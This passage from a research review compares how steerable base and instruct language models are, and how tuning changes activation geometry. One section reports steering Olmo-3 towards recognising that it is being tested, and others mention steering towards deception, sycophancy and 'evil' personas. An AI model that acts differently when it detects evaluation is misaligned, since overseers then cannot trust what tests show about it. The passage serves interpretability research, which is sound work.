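At α = 0.5, the 4B base model switches 30% of the time and the instruct model 0%. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the instruct model's switch rate jumps to nearly 100%, while the base model's rises gradually, peaks at 80% and then declines. Testing only at 0.5 would therefore give the opposite answer from testing only at 0.7. When each model is steered at its best strength, the instruct model still leads by 20 points at 4B and by 55 at 1B.

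### What the controls on base models show

Wu and colleagues tested, without steering, whether base models call tools badly because they fail to begin their answers in JSON. They gave the models 150 requests from a standard function-calling benchmark, using either a plain prompt or the same prompt with the start of the JSON answer added. The addition raised the Qwen-3-4B base model's accuracy from 58% to 80% but did not help the Gemma base models, whose accuracy fell from 3.3% to 2.0% at 1B and from 2.0% to 1.3% at 4B. Failure to open the JSON answer therefore accounts for some of Qwen's errors but doesn't explain Gemma's poor calls. It also can't explain the steering gap, because every prompt in the steering tests already contained the start of the answer.

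Another control shows that the 4B base model can be steered as reliably as the instruct model with a modified vector. Wu and colleagues kept only the part of each steering vector along the output direction of the target's first token, and scaled it up to the length of the whole vector. This switched all 30 pairs in both Gemma-3-4B models, whereas the ordinary vectors switched 97% in the instruct model and 50% in the base model. The base model's ordinary vectors were also less aligned with that output direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07, compared with 0.12 in the instruct model. The base model's weaker result in this pair of models may therefore come from the vectors that the method extracts, rather than from resistance to steering at the last layer.

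The same explanation does not fit Llama. Its instruct vectors are also better aligned with the output direction than its base vectors (0.18 against 0.12), but the two models tied at 77% in this test. Adding a short description of each tool to the prompt broke the tie, raising the instruct model to 90% and lowering the base model to 50%.

These 30-pair tests are also relevant to Xu's account of pretraining. Qwen-2.5-7B's base model, which had seen instruction data, switched 53% of pairs without descriptions, and its instruct version switched 97%. Llama's base model did better than Qwen's, the reverse of their order in the analogy study. The Qwen 3 base models varied even more: 13% at 0.6B, 77% at 1.7B, 70% at 4B, 10% at 8B and 97% at 14B. Models from one generation probably share most of their pretraining recipe, so the amount of instruction data is unlikely to explain the difference between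 10% and 97%.

### Short answers that suit base models

Some tasks, such as completing "The plural of mouse is", need no conversation, so a base model can do them as naturally as an instruct model. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used 12 such tasks, including antonyms, capitals, past tenses and translation into Spanish. The base and instruct models in three pairs were given the same eight phrasings of each task. The steering vector is the difference between the mean activations on prompts with five worked examples and on prompts with none, so adding it should convey the task to a model that sees only the bare prompt. Nadaf tried all layers and a range of strengths, and reported the best accuracy for each model.

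Steered instruct models were more accurate by 21 percentage points in Llama, 9 in Gemma and 7 in Mistral. Nadaf also reports accuracy without steering for every task, which makes it possible to work out the gains. The averages over the 12 tasks are:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 22% | 47% | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 27% | 68% | 41 |
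| Gemma-2-9B base | 32% | 67% | 35 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 39% | 76% | 36 |
| Mistral-7B base | 19% | 44% | 25 |
| Mistral-7B instruct | 21% | 51% | 31 |

In Gemma, the instruct model led the base model by 9 points under steering, but most of that lead was there before steering, and the two models gained almost the same number of points. But the instruct model had less room to improve, and steering corrected about 60% of its errors, compared with 51% of the base model's. In Llama, most of the instruct model's lead appeared only under steering.

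Nadaf's Gemma result limits what one can conclude from the analogy study. Xu called the same Gemma-2-9B base model behaviourally inert, but in Nadaf's test its steered accuracy was higher than the Mistral instruct model's and about the same as the Llama instruct model's. The analogy direction may still be inert in this model, but the model responds to steering when it can express the result as a short completion.

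Differences in ability explain some of the gap between the Llama models. On naming the category that a thing belongs to, the base model reached only 9% even with five worked examples, so a vector made from those examples carried little useful information. Steering also took it to 9%, against 41% for the instruct model. But steering also worked better in the instruct model on two tasks where both models used the examples about equally well. On capitals, the base and instruct models scored 84% and 86% with worked examples, and 67% and 92% with steering. On the colours of objects, they scored 49% and 50% with examples, and 36% and 72% with steering.

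### Steering at successive stages of training

Steering a model after each stage of training can show where the difference arises. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared four versions of Olmo-3 at both 7B and 32B: the base model, the versions after SFT and after DPO, and the final reasoning model. They steered the models towards treating a prompt as a test, using a vector from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They scaled the vector to the average size of the activations, which makes α easier to compare between versions than in the analogy and tool-calling studies.

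A judge scored outputs from 0 to 3 for how clearly they showed awareness of being tested. The effect of steering grew at each stage of training and became concentrated in fewer layers. Steering raised the average score by at most about 0.7 in the final 7B model and 0.2 in the final 32B model.

The growth after SFT is especially informative because nearly the same vector had a larger effect on the output as training went on. The cosine similarity between the vectors from any two of the later stages was at least 0.998, whereas the vectors in the tool-calling test on Gemma differed. Part of the last increase could still come from the final model's long reasoning before it answers, which gives it more opportunity to mention a test. The judge marks only what the model writes, and without steering the base models almost never mentioned a test.

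### A method that works worse after tuning

In the broadest survey, *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found that which model responds better depends on the intervention. They tested two methods that try to replace worked examples with a vector, using 11 tasks similar to Nadaf's. The tests covered up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

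The experimenters built each function vector by summing the average outputs of a small set of attention heads, then added it to the model's activation. They took each task vector from the activation at one layer on a prompt with five worked examples, and used it to replace the model's entire activation at a token. On average, function vectors worked better, and task vectors worse, in models that had further training after pretraining. The advantage of instruct models under added vectors therefore doesn't extend to every way of changing their activations. Results also varied widely between models, and many showed no improvement from steering.

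## How does tuning change the geometry of activations?

If the same kind of vector has more effect after tuning, that may be because tuning has rearranged the activation space it acts in. To study this, researchers run a model on many prompts and record one activation for each. With 1,000 prompts and activations of 4,096 numbers, they get a cloud of 1,000 points in 4,096-dimensional space. The cloud may be round, long and thin, or broken into clumps, and tuning may change its shape. Published studies seem to disagree about the direction of the change, largely because they measure different things.

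### Counting effective dimensions

Activations rarely fill all the dimensions of their space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which they vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The variance along each direction is λ. If a few variances are large and the rest are tiny, the activations lie close to a space with only a few dimensions, however many numbers each activation contains.

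The participation ratio turns the list of variances into a single count:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Suppose the variances are 4, 1 and 1. Their sum squared is 6² = 36, and the sum of their squares is 16 + 1 + 1 = 18. The participation ratio is 36/18 = 2, so the cloud has two effective dimensions although its points vary in three directions. Three equal variances would give 3, and a single non-zero variance would give 1.

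Counts of this kind go by the general name of effective rank. The version called RankMe uses entropy. It converts each variance into its share of the total, pᵢ, and computes

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

For variances of 4, 1 and 1, the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and RankMe is about 2.4. Squaring makes the participation ratio depend mostly on the largest variances, while RankMe gives more weight to a long tail of small ones. The two measures can move in opposite directions. A cloud with half its variance in one direction and 1% in each of 50 others has a participation ratio of 3.9 and a RankMe of 14. If training turned it into a cloud with five equal variances, the participation ratio would rise to 5 and RankMe would fall to 5.

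### Effective rank at each stage of training

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked RankMe during the training of several open models. During pretraining, before any tuning, RankMe collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again as the activations consolidated along their main directions.

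For the later stages they used Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from the Llama-3.1-8B base model with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. They recorded the last token's activation at the last layer, which the model uses to predict the next token. RankMe rose steadily during SFT, rose further during DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. Comparing only the base and final models would have shown just the net change.

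Li and colleagues suggest that SFT adds dimensions because the model learns many specific pairs of instructions and answers. To support this, they fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model on one set of conversations. Later checkpoints did better on similar conversations but no better on a different set. This evidence is indirect because the experiment varied the length of pretraining, not the change in RankMe during SFT.

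DPO's loss has the same mathematical form as the contrastive losses used to train image models, with the rejected answer as the only negative example. Contrastive training tends to spread representations out, so DPO may do the same.

The fall in effective dimensions under RLVR coincided with a narrower range of answers. On problems from a maths competition, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR beat its DPO predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but lost to it when each had 256. RLVR had made the model more likely to find a solution in a few attempts but less likely to find an unusual one. This is consistent with the fall in dimensions, although Li and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational, and the stage-by-stage result comes from a single model.

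The choice of layer also matters, because most steering takes place in the middle of a model, while a change in the variety of predicted tokens would show most directly in the last layer. Li and colleagues found the phases of pretraining in the intermediate layers as well, but they did not check those layers for SFT, DPO or RLVR.

### Eight matched pairs on one-word questions

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) compared eight matched pairs of models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 73 billion parameters. The prompts were 14 simple questions, such as whether 2 + 2 equals 4, each in 16 versions. The versions differed in wording, formatting instructions and whether irrelevant text came first, but had the same meaning and correct one-word answer.

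Guda divides each activation into parts before counting dimensions. The first step removes the component along the output direction of the token the model is about to predict. PCA on the rest then finds the few directions in which the prompts differ most, called the main directions here. A second set contains about ten directions along which the prompts differ less, and the remainder covers more than 99% of the dimensions. The table gives participation ratios, averaged over five depths in each model.

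| Pair | Main directions, base | Main directions, instruct | Remainder, base | Remainder, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 2.9 | 4.0 | 47.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 9B | 3.6 | 4.7 | 38.3 | 34.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.6 | 4.7 | 54.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 72B | 4.9 | 4.3 | 64.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama 70B | 5.0 | 4.0 | 54.8 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 5.3 | 3.7 | 53.8 | 45.7 |
| Gemma 27B | 5.4 | 3.8 | 60.2 | 33.0 |
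| Mixtral 8×7B | 7.2 | 5.0 | 63.8 | 61.1 |

In the main directions, the base models have between 2.89 and 7.21 effective dimensions, and the instruct models have between 3.6 and 5.0, by Guda's figures. Tuning narrowed the range by raising the count in the two lowest base models and lowering it in the five highest. The individual changes are hard to interpret because the count also varies between layers. In the Mistral base model, the count's standard deviation across the five depths was 3.2, while tuning changed the average for the main directions by at most 2.2 in any pair of base and instruct models.

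The participation ratio of the remainder fell in all eight pairs, a more consistent change that Guda gives less attention. It dropped from 60 to 33 in Gemma 27B, but the drop in Mixtral was negligible.

Tuning had a clearer effect on how the prompts are arranged within the main directions. Guda measured how much higher the cosine similarity is between prompts that ask the same question than between prompts that ask different questions, in standard deviations. This gap rose in every pair of models, from 0.47–1.35 in the base models to 1.55–1.91 in the instruct models. The prompts also became more tightly packed, as the distance from a prompt to its nearest neighbours, relative to the average distance between prompts, fell from 0.31–0.40 to 0.21–0.27.

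Sensitivity to paraphrase also fell after tuning. Rewording a question shifted the main directions by up to 0.26 standard deviations in the base models, but by no more than 0.063 in any instruct model. The Gemma 27B and Mistral 7B base models were the most sensitive. Models that were already insensitive to wording before tuning remained so.

These changes could plausibly help someone making a steering vector, because if wording affects the activations less, a difference in means has less unrelated variation to average out. Finding out whether such measures predict steerability requires a separate test, which the next section covers.

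### How much the prompts matter

Guda's counts depend heavily on the prompts. The ten instruct models in the study averaged 4.0 effective dimensions in the main directions on the one-word questions. They averaged 13.6, more than three times as many, on 96 opening sentences of stories, which they could continue in any way. Tuning had a smaller effect, lowering the average of the eight pairs from 4.9 to 4.3.

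All the comparisons between base and instruct models use the one-word questions. These prompts are mostly instructions, such as to answer in exactly one word without punctuation, and there is evidence that base and instruct activations differ mainly on this kind of input. An instruct model is trained to follow such instructions, so it is probably about to write "Yes" or "No", whereas a base model may be about to write something else. Some of the improved separation may therefore come from the answer the instruct model is about to give.

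Model size, by contrast, made little difference. Llama 70B's activations are twice as wide as Llama 8B's, yet both instruct models have 4.0 effective dimensions in the main directions. Guda cites Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023), who estimated the intrinsic dimension of OPT models from the distances between neighbouring points and found that it stayed at around 10 as the width of the activations grew from 1,024 to 4,096. Cheng and colleagues (2025) later found that the dimension is higher in a band of intermediate layers, so a count from one layer does not describe the whole model.

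### Whether activations cluster by emotion

Effective rank describes the overall spread of a cloud but not whether the points for one concept lie together. The silhouette score measures that. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. Then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the whole cloud is the average over all points. It is close to 1 if the clusters are tight and far apart, around 0 if they overlap, and negative if most points are closer to another cluster than to their own. A point with a = 4 and b = 5 scores 0.2.

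In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) applied the score to three matched pairs, using texts about eight emotions. One set of 80 texts named emotions outright, with words such as "devastated". The other set had 96 short scenes that Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote without emotion words. A scene of grief, for example, describes a table set for two with one plate untouched. Keeman grouped the same activations in two ways, by emotion and by set.

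| Model | Silhouette by emotion | Silhouette by text set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 0.042 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 0.040 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 0.044 | 0.117 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Gemma-2-9B base | 0.089 | 0.072 |
| Gemma-2-9B instruct | 0.038 | 0.133 |

In Llama-8B, the score for emotion doubled after tuning, and the score for the text set fell by almost half. The activations went from mainly reflecting whether a text contained emotion words to mainly reflecting which emotion it conveyed. Cosine similarity showed the same shift. Texts from different sets were more similar when they conveyed the same emotion than when they conveyed different ones, and this gap grew from 0.011 in the base model to 0.107 in the instruct model.

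Gemma-9B changed in the opposite direction. Its score for emotion fell from 0.089 to 0.038, and its score for the text set nearly doubled. Llama-1B hardly changed. Keeman concludes that tuning reorganises emotions the model already represents, and suggests that Gemma's pretraining may achieve what Llama gets only from tuning. That would explain why Gemma's base model scored high, but not why tuning lowered the score.

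The choice of layer is another possible explanation. Keeman measured geometry at each model's peak layer, where a simple classifier best distinguished the emotions. On the texts with emotion words, this was layer 18 in the Llama-8B base model and 32 in its instruct version, but layer 33 in the Gemma base model and 22 in its instruct version. If the silhouette scores come from the same layers, the deeper layer has the higher score in both of these pairs. Llama-1B's peak layers were 12 and 11, and its scores were almost equal. Separating the effect of tuning from that of depth would require a comparison at matched depths.

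Keeman labels the geometric part of the study exploratory, and all the scores are low. A score of 0.091 means that the nearest other emotion is about 10% further from a point than the point's own emotion is. Keeman also ran 48 tests of whether scenes with the same emotion but different topics lie closer together than scenes with different emotions. None was significant after correction for the number of tests.

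The emotions are still easy to read from every model. On the scenes without emotion words, the classifier scored 0.988 for the Llama-8B base model and 0.981 for the instruct model, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the Gemma models, it scored 0.989 and 0.987. The classifier can score this high while the silhouette is near zero because the silhouette uses distance across all dimensions. If grief and rage differ reliably along one direction but vary widely in thousands of others, a classifier can use that direction even though it barely affects the overall distances. A steering vector also needs only a direction, so a low silhouette score does not mean that a concept will be hard to steer.

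### The singular values of the weights

A model computes its activations by passing a text through its weights, which researchers can also compare before and after tuning. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) compares the weights for 29 transitions between training stages, in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The training methods include SFT, DPO and several kinds of reinforcement learning.

They use the singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into separate routes from input to output. Each route takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a strength called a singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. Training can change the singular values or which input directions map to which output directions. If the matrix isn't square, training can also connect the layer to directions that the original matrix didn't use.

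The singular values hardly changed. For every step, the average cosine similarity between a matrix's list of singular values before and after was above 0.9999. Cosine similarity mostly reflects the largest values, so Qi and colleagues also measured the biggest change in any single value, as a percentage of the largest singular value. This averaged under 0.3% in light SFT runs and reached 8.6% in the heaviest run, on Qwen3-8B, where the total change to the weights was 29% of their original size. The stable rank of the matrices, another count of effective dimensions, changed by at most about 3%.

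Most of the update therefore went into new connections between directions. In nine of the eleven SFT runs, changes in strength made up at most about 1% of the update's energy (its squared size). This figure is not very striking on its own, because even a random change would put very little energy into the strengths. A square matrix with 4,096 routes has 4,096 strengths but nearly 17 million possible pairings of inputs with outputs.

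A better test is to undo the changes in strength and see whether the model gets worse. Qi and colleagues did this in 25 cases where training had raised the average score on five maths benchmarks. In 24 of them, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen model's score dropped from 49 to 29, and it kept reconsidering its answer, often without ever giving one.

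In a control experiment on the heaviest SFT run, undoing the changes in strength lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing an equally large random part of the update lowered it by 15.2. In most other cases, the changes in strength were too small for the comparison to be informative.

### How weights can keep their singular values while activations change shape

Suppose a matrix has two routes with strengths 2 and 1, and its input has variance 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The route with strength 2 doubles every value it acts on, which multiplies the variance by 4. The shape of the output therefore depends on which route acts on which direction.

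| Arrangement | Singular values | Output variances | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong route reads the first direction | 2 and 1 | 16 and 1 | 1.1 |
| Strong route reads the second direction | 2 and 1 | 4 and 4 | 2 |

Swapping the inputs nearly doubles the effective dimension of the output without changing the singular values. Qi and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with either a rise or a fall in the effective rank of activations, which they did not measure.

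The clusters for one concept can also change without much effect on the activations as a whole. The centres of eight emotion clusters differ in at most seven independent directions, out of 4,096 in Llama-8B. Tuning could therefore move those centres apart without changing the effective rank over all text, or pull them together while the rank rose.

The results of Li and colleagues and Guda are harder to reconcile, because both concern the spread of activations in general. Li and colleagues found that RankMe rose during SFT and DPO in Tülu, whereas Guda found that the participation ratio of the remainder fell in every pair. The two measures weight small variances differently, and the studies used different layers and prompts. Guda's instruct models also went through different combinations of training stages, some of which may have lowered the rank after SFT had raised it. Any of these differences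 could explain the discrepancy, but neither study applied both measures to the same model, so the results may really conflict.

### Variance and influence on the output

Effective rank weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which is a poor guide to how much that direction matters for the output. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions of greatest variance from the activations of OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on a set of science questions only fell from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten reduced accuracy to 15.5%. Guda found that the output direction of the predicted token is nearly perpendicular to the directions of greatest variance, with an average angle of 84° to 87°, depending on the prompts.

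High-variance directions can still affect what a model writes. Guda scrambled 12 main directions at every step while instruct models continued a story, and the first token changed in 64% of cases. Many outputs also changed in kind, for example from telling the story to commenting on it. Scrambling 12 random directions left about two thirds of the outputs essentially the same. The science questions only required the model to choose between given answers, which may be why it could answer them without its main directions.

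A change in steerability may also be too small to show up in whole-model measures. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 reasoning model, Qi and colleagues found that SFT changed the weights by 25% of their original size, and that DPO and reinforcement learning together then changed them by only 0.2%. But the nearly constant vector that Heidari and colleagues used on Olmo-3 had a growing effect on the output during those later stages, so a very small change in the weights was apparently enough to make the model respond more strongly.

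## Do geometric measures predict how well a model can be steered?

Guda found that, in eight matched pairs, tuning packs the activations for prompts with the same meaning closer together. This could help explain why instruct models usually respond better to steering, but only if this closer grouping makes a model easier to steer. Researchers have tested that idea mainly by comparing behaviours within one model, where some geometric measures predict fairly well which behaviours respond. There is much less evidence on whether the same measures predict which model in a matched pair responds better.

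### Agreement and separation in one chat model

A difference in means is an average over many pairs of examples, whose individual differences may point in different directions. Braun and colleagues measure how closely these directions align as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the resulting steering vector. Suppose one pair gives the difference (3, 4) and another gives (3, −4). Each has length 5, but their average is (3, 0), with length 3, because the second entries cancel. Each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the steering vector.

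Their other measure is how well the examples with and without the trait separate along the steering direction. They project every activation onto the line through the two averages and compute

d′ = (distance between the averages) / √(mean of the two variances)

If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If each standard deviation is 2 instead, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily, although the averages are still 2 apart.

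Braun and colleagues tested both measures on Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13, using 36 multiple-choice datasets. They made each steering vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Datasets with higher agreement or a higher d′ showed larger steering effects and had fewer anti-steerable inputs, where steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same model and datasets, shows how much the differences between pairs cancel out when averaged. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable, more than four times as long. If all differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets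 and below 0.25 in the least steerable. The relative variation in length was similar in steerable and unsteerable datasets, so the main problem seems to be that the differences point in conflicting directions.

Cancellation also shortens the steering vector. A shorter vector has less effect at the same α, so part of the link between agreement and effect size may come from length alone. The link between agreement and anti-steerable inputs is better evidence, because lengthening a vector enlarges a small effect without reversing it.

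Braun stresses that the results are correlational, so raising agreement may not improve steering. In the thesis, for example, adding instructions to the prompts used to make the vectors raised agreement but did not improve steering. Anything that all the positive prompts share and the negative prompts lack, such as the wording of an instruction, can raise agreement without bringing the vector closer to the behaviour.

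### Six newer instruct models

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, repeated the test more broadly. They used six instruct models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 38 multiple-choice datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. For every combination of dataset and layer, they compared several measures with the slope of the logit difference against α. Their best predictor resembles d′ but counts variation in all directions:

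signal-to-noise ratio = (length of v)² / (total variance with the trait + total variance without it)

The table gives correlations with steerability. The last two columns remove the average differences between datasets or between layers.

| Measure | Range across the six models | Dataset differences removed | Layer differences removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
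| Agreement between pairs | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Manifold capacity, which reflects how few random dimensions are enough to separate the two groups with a flat boundary, adds little to the simpler measures. Agreement still works well in models other than Llama 2, and it helps predict both which datasets respond to steering and which layers to steer.

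Intrinsic dimension is the measure closest to the effective ranks that Li and Guda tracked through tuning, but it is the weakest predictor of steerability. Its correlation with steerability was negative on the personality datasets in all six models and positive on the truthfulness and safety datasets. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured the dimension of the differences between paired activations, not of activations in general, so their measure is only loosely comparable to effective rank. Still, the inconsistent correlation gives little reason to expect that a change in dimension after tuning would make a model easier or harder to steer.

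To find out why separation predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from known features, one of which was the target. In 6,000 runs, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means aligned with the target feature. This suggests that good separation matters because it yields an accurate vector. The correlation is high partly because the experiment varied the gap between the two groups, and a wider gap raises both quantities. The artificial activations did not pass through any later layers, so the experiment tests only how accurately one can extract a vector, not how a model responds to it.

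### Fifty behaviours and no correlation

By contrast, Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no significant correlation between separation and the average trait score (correlation −0.045, rank correlation −0.122). They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits and impressions of public figures. They made each vector from 200 examples, and GPT-4.1 scored the free-text answers from 0 to 100.

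This result is compatible with Braun's because Bas and Novak tested a different measure. They describe separation as the size of the difference between positive and negative activations, without dividing by the spread within each group. Elsewhere they describe it as a difference in trait scores, which would not be a geometric measure.

Dividing by the spread can make a large difference. On the personality datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that steerability in Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.70 with the signal-to-noise ratio but −0.03 with the squared length of the vector. In the Qwen and Gemma models, however, length alone had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.72 with steerability. Even in Llama 3.1 8B, its rank correlation was 0.49, so the missing division probably doesn't explain the whole discrepancy.

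The outcomes also differed. Braun's slope covers α from −1.5 to 1.5, whereas Bas and Novak tested α from 1 to 20 and found that trait scores rose at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout. With this pattern, a longer vector can score worse than a shorter one at the same α. Suppose two vectors point the same way, with lengths 1 and 2, and the trait score peaks when α times the length is 4. At α = 4 the shorter vector is at its peak, but the longer one peaked at α = 2. A measure that correctly predicts the initial rise could therefore fail to predict the average score.

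How well steering worked also depended on the kind of behaviour, in ways that separation may not capture. Steering gave an average trait score of 91 for personality traits but only 51 for public figures, while asking the same model to play the role gave 88 and 89 respectively. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a model's disposition but cannot supply biographical knowledge. If so, a vector for Marie Curie might separate its examples perfectly and still produce a poor impression of her.

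Another experiment fits the view that raw distance is misleading. When Bas and Novak used more examples to make a vector for a vegan persona, the distance between the averages shrank but steering improved. With few examples, random variation doesn't average out and makes the vector longer. For example, if the true difference has length 3 and the pairs' differences have a total variance of 160, the expected squared length of the vector is 9 + 160/n for n pairs, which gives a length of about 5 with 10 pairs and about 3.3 with 100.

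Bas and Novak's result is therefore good evidence against using raw distance to predict trait scores in free text. Agreement or d′ might predict those scores better, but the evidence for those measures comes from multiple-choice questions.

### A predictor tested on base models

Braun studied only instruct models, as did Bhattarai and Alhanai. Bas and Novak don't say which version of Llama 3.1 8B they used, but it played roles successfully when asked, which suggests it was the instruct model. Billa (2026) used mainly base models in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*.

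Billa's predictor uses the logit lens, which converts an activation from an intermediate layer into token scores as if it came from the last layer. Its accuracy is the share of prompts for which the correct answer gets the highest score. Billa tested 24 concepts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as whether a place is in Europe or Asia. For each concept, Billa compared the highest accuracy at any layer with the largest rise in the target word's probability under steering. The rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in five base models from the Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

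Concepts that score near zero on both measures contribute to these correlations. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, and at least 0.84 in the other three models. Across a more varied set of tasks, which differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant.

Separability alone did not predict steerability well in this setting. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained classifier could tell the groups apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect because the information there was not in a form that the output step could use. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer where the classifier was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

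Billa's measure suits behaviours that amount to choosing the next word. In Gemma-2-2B it pointed to the last few layers for nearly every task, but Panickssery and colleagues steered sycophancy and refusal best near the middle of Llama 2 Chat. The measure may therefore be less useful for traits that develop over a whole answer.

### Steerability as a property of the behaviour

Much of what these measures predict seems to be shared across models. Tan and colleagues ranked 40 datasets by steerability in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.59 when they added instructions for or against the behaviour to the test prompts. Because the models differ in size, architecture and training data, they conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The variation in steerability between inputs in a dataset was less consistent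 across the models, with a correlation of 0.47. Each behaviour had only one dataset, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the behaviour from the effect of how its questions were written.

Billa's base models show a similar pattern. Logit-lens accuracy in Gemma-2-2B predicted steering in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. Those two models' own accuracy predicted it only slightly better, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.91. This suggests that most of the predictive power comes from the concept rather than the model. Both models in a matched pair are tested on the same concepts, so the concepts cannot explain why one is easier to steer than the other.

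The rank correlation can also be high when two models differ greatly in how strongly they respond. If an instruct model responded exactly twice as strongly as its base on every behaviour, the behaviours would rank in the same order for both.

### From behaviours to matched pairs

A measure can predict steerability perfectly within each model and still wrongly predict which of two models is easier to steer. In this invented example, the slope is twice the agreement in the base model and four times the agreement in the instruct model.

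| Behaviour | Agreement, base | Slope, base | Agreement, instruct | Slope, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Refusal | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Corrigibility | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Within each model, behaviours with higher agreement have steeper slopes. But tuning made the slopes steeper even though it lowered agreement for every behaviour. This can happen because agreement and d′ describe activations at the steered layer, while the effect on the output also depends on how later layers process the added vector. Within one model, those layers have the same weights for every behaviour, but tuning changes the weights.

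Billa's results for five sizes of Pythia, all base models, show that the problem isn't only hypothetical. The table gives averages over 23 concepts.

| Pythia model | Logit-lens accuracy | Rise in target probability |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 0.075 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 0.111 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 0.118 | 0.037 |

Accuracy rises steadily with model size, but the 410M model responded most to steering despite having the second-lowest accuracy. The rank correlation between accuracy and response to steering was only 0.4 across the five models, whereas across concepts it was between 0.68 and 0.86 in every model except the smallest. Accuracy was therefore better at predicting which concepts respond to steering than which models do, though five models are too few for a firm estimate.

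However, when Bhattarai and Alhanai pooled their six models, the signal-to-noise ratio still had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so the relationship seems to be on a roughly similar scale in all of them. But all six are instruct models, and most of the pooled variation is between datasets and layers, which could hide a consistent gap between two models.

The evidence from matched pairs is indirect and mixed. Billa lists both the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B but does not report how their steerability compares. In the tool-calling study by Wu, Wang and colleagues, better alignment with the output direction coincided with more successful switches in the Gemma-3-4B pair but not in the Llama pair.

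## Are the steering directions formed in pretraining or by tuning?

When an instruct model responds more strongly to steering than its base model, tuning may have created the direction or strengthened the response to a direction formed in pretraining. One way to investigate is to make vectors from pretraining checkpoints and test them in the finished instruct model.

### Seventeen checkpoints of one model

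In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, whose developers publish its intermediate checkpoints. They looked for persona vectors, which are differences in means for character traits, at 17 checkpoints from 4 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens into pretraining. The traits were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

The usual method for extracting persona vectors uses a system prompt that tells the model to show the trait, but a base model has not learned to obey such prompts. The experimenters instead described a character called Alex, for example as malicious or kind, and began a sentence about a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet, for the model to continue. A judge scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the experimenters kept only those that scored above 50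 on both. They averaged the activations over the generated tokens and subtracted one average from the other, as in the usual method.

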